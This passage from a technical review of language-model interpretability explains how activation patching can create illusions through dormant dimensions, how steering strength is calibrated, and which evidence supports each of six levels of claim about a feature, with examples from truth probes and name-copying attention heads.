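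An edit can push activations outside their normal range and produce behaviour that the model would never show by itself. Suppose x₁ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, x₂ is always zero, and the output is y = x₂. The model does not use the concept of truth. A researcher patches the activations along the direction (1, 1), from a true statement into a false one. This changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The output changes only because the edit wrote the concept into x₂, which normally never varies, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses the concept.

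Nadaf cites Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that interventions can act through such dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion in that work would also cover sensible explanations. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ both carry the concept and the output is again y = x₂. The diagonal direction then correctly describes how the layer represents the concept, but half of the edit still goes into x₁, which does not affect the output.

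Copying only x₂ from another statement separates the two cases. This changes nothing if x₂ is normally zero, but has the same effect on the output as the diagonal patch if x₂ normally carries the concept. In a real layer, the equivalent test is to edit only the directions that later components use, and to check that natural activations vary along them. This is harder when many nonlinear components take input from the layer, because no single subspace contains everything they use.

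The strength of an edit also matters, because a large edit can succeed without showing much about how the network normally operates. Nadaf tried multiples of each function vector up to five times its natural length and reported the best result over all multiples and layers, which is a fair test of whether steering can work at all. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of their ablations on half of the problems and confirmed the effects on the other half. Tiwari and colleagues checked that, on average, removing shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length, while removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but changed fewer answers.

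### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature and the evidence that each one requires.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Representation: the activations contain information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that does not see the activations |
| Accessibility: a certain kind of decoder can recover the feature's value | A decoder of that kind explains at least a stated share of the variance |
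| Identification: the feature's direction is known | A method recovers the true directions from activations, apart from their order, sign and scale |
| Functional substitution: a reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| Causal deployment: the feature affects behaviour | Removing or steering it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
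| Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation describes the computation | It predicts internal and behavioural effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the claims above it in the table. Adding a vector to the activations may change the model's behaviour even if the model never produces that vector itself, so successful steering does not show that the model uses the vector to represent the concept. A decoder may recover a feature's value without identifying the feature's direction, for example when it uses other units to cancel noise. A reconstruction may preserve the model's answers but produce them through a different computation.

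A linear probe can read the truth direction in Gemma-2-9B, and removing that direction affects some answers. Establishing causal deployment also requires evidence about the pathway. More answers changed from "True" to "False" than the reverse, so it remains unclear whether the direction acts as a signal about truth or as a general bias. The experiment on attention heads comes closer to showing mechanistic faithfulness. If the heads copy names, their contribution should follow whatever name they read, and it did at all three model sizes tested and in a separately trained model.
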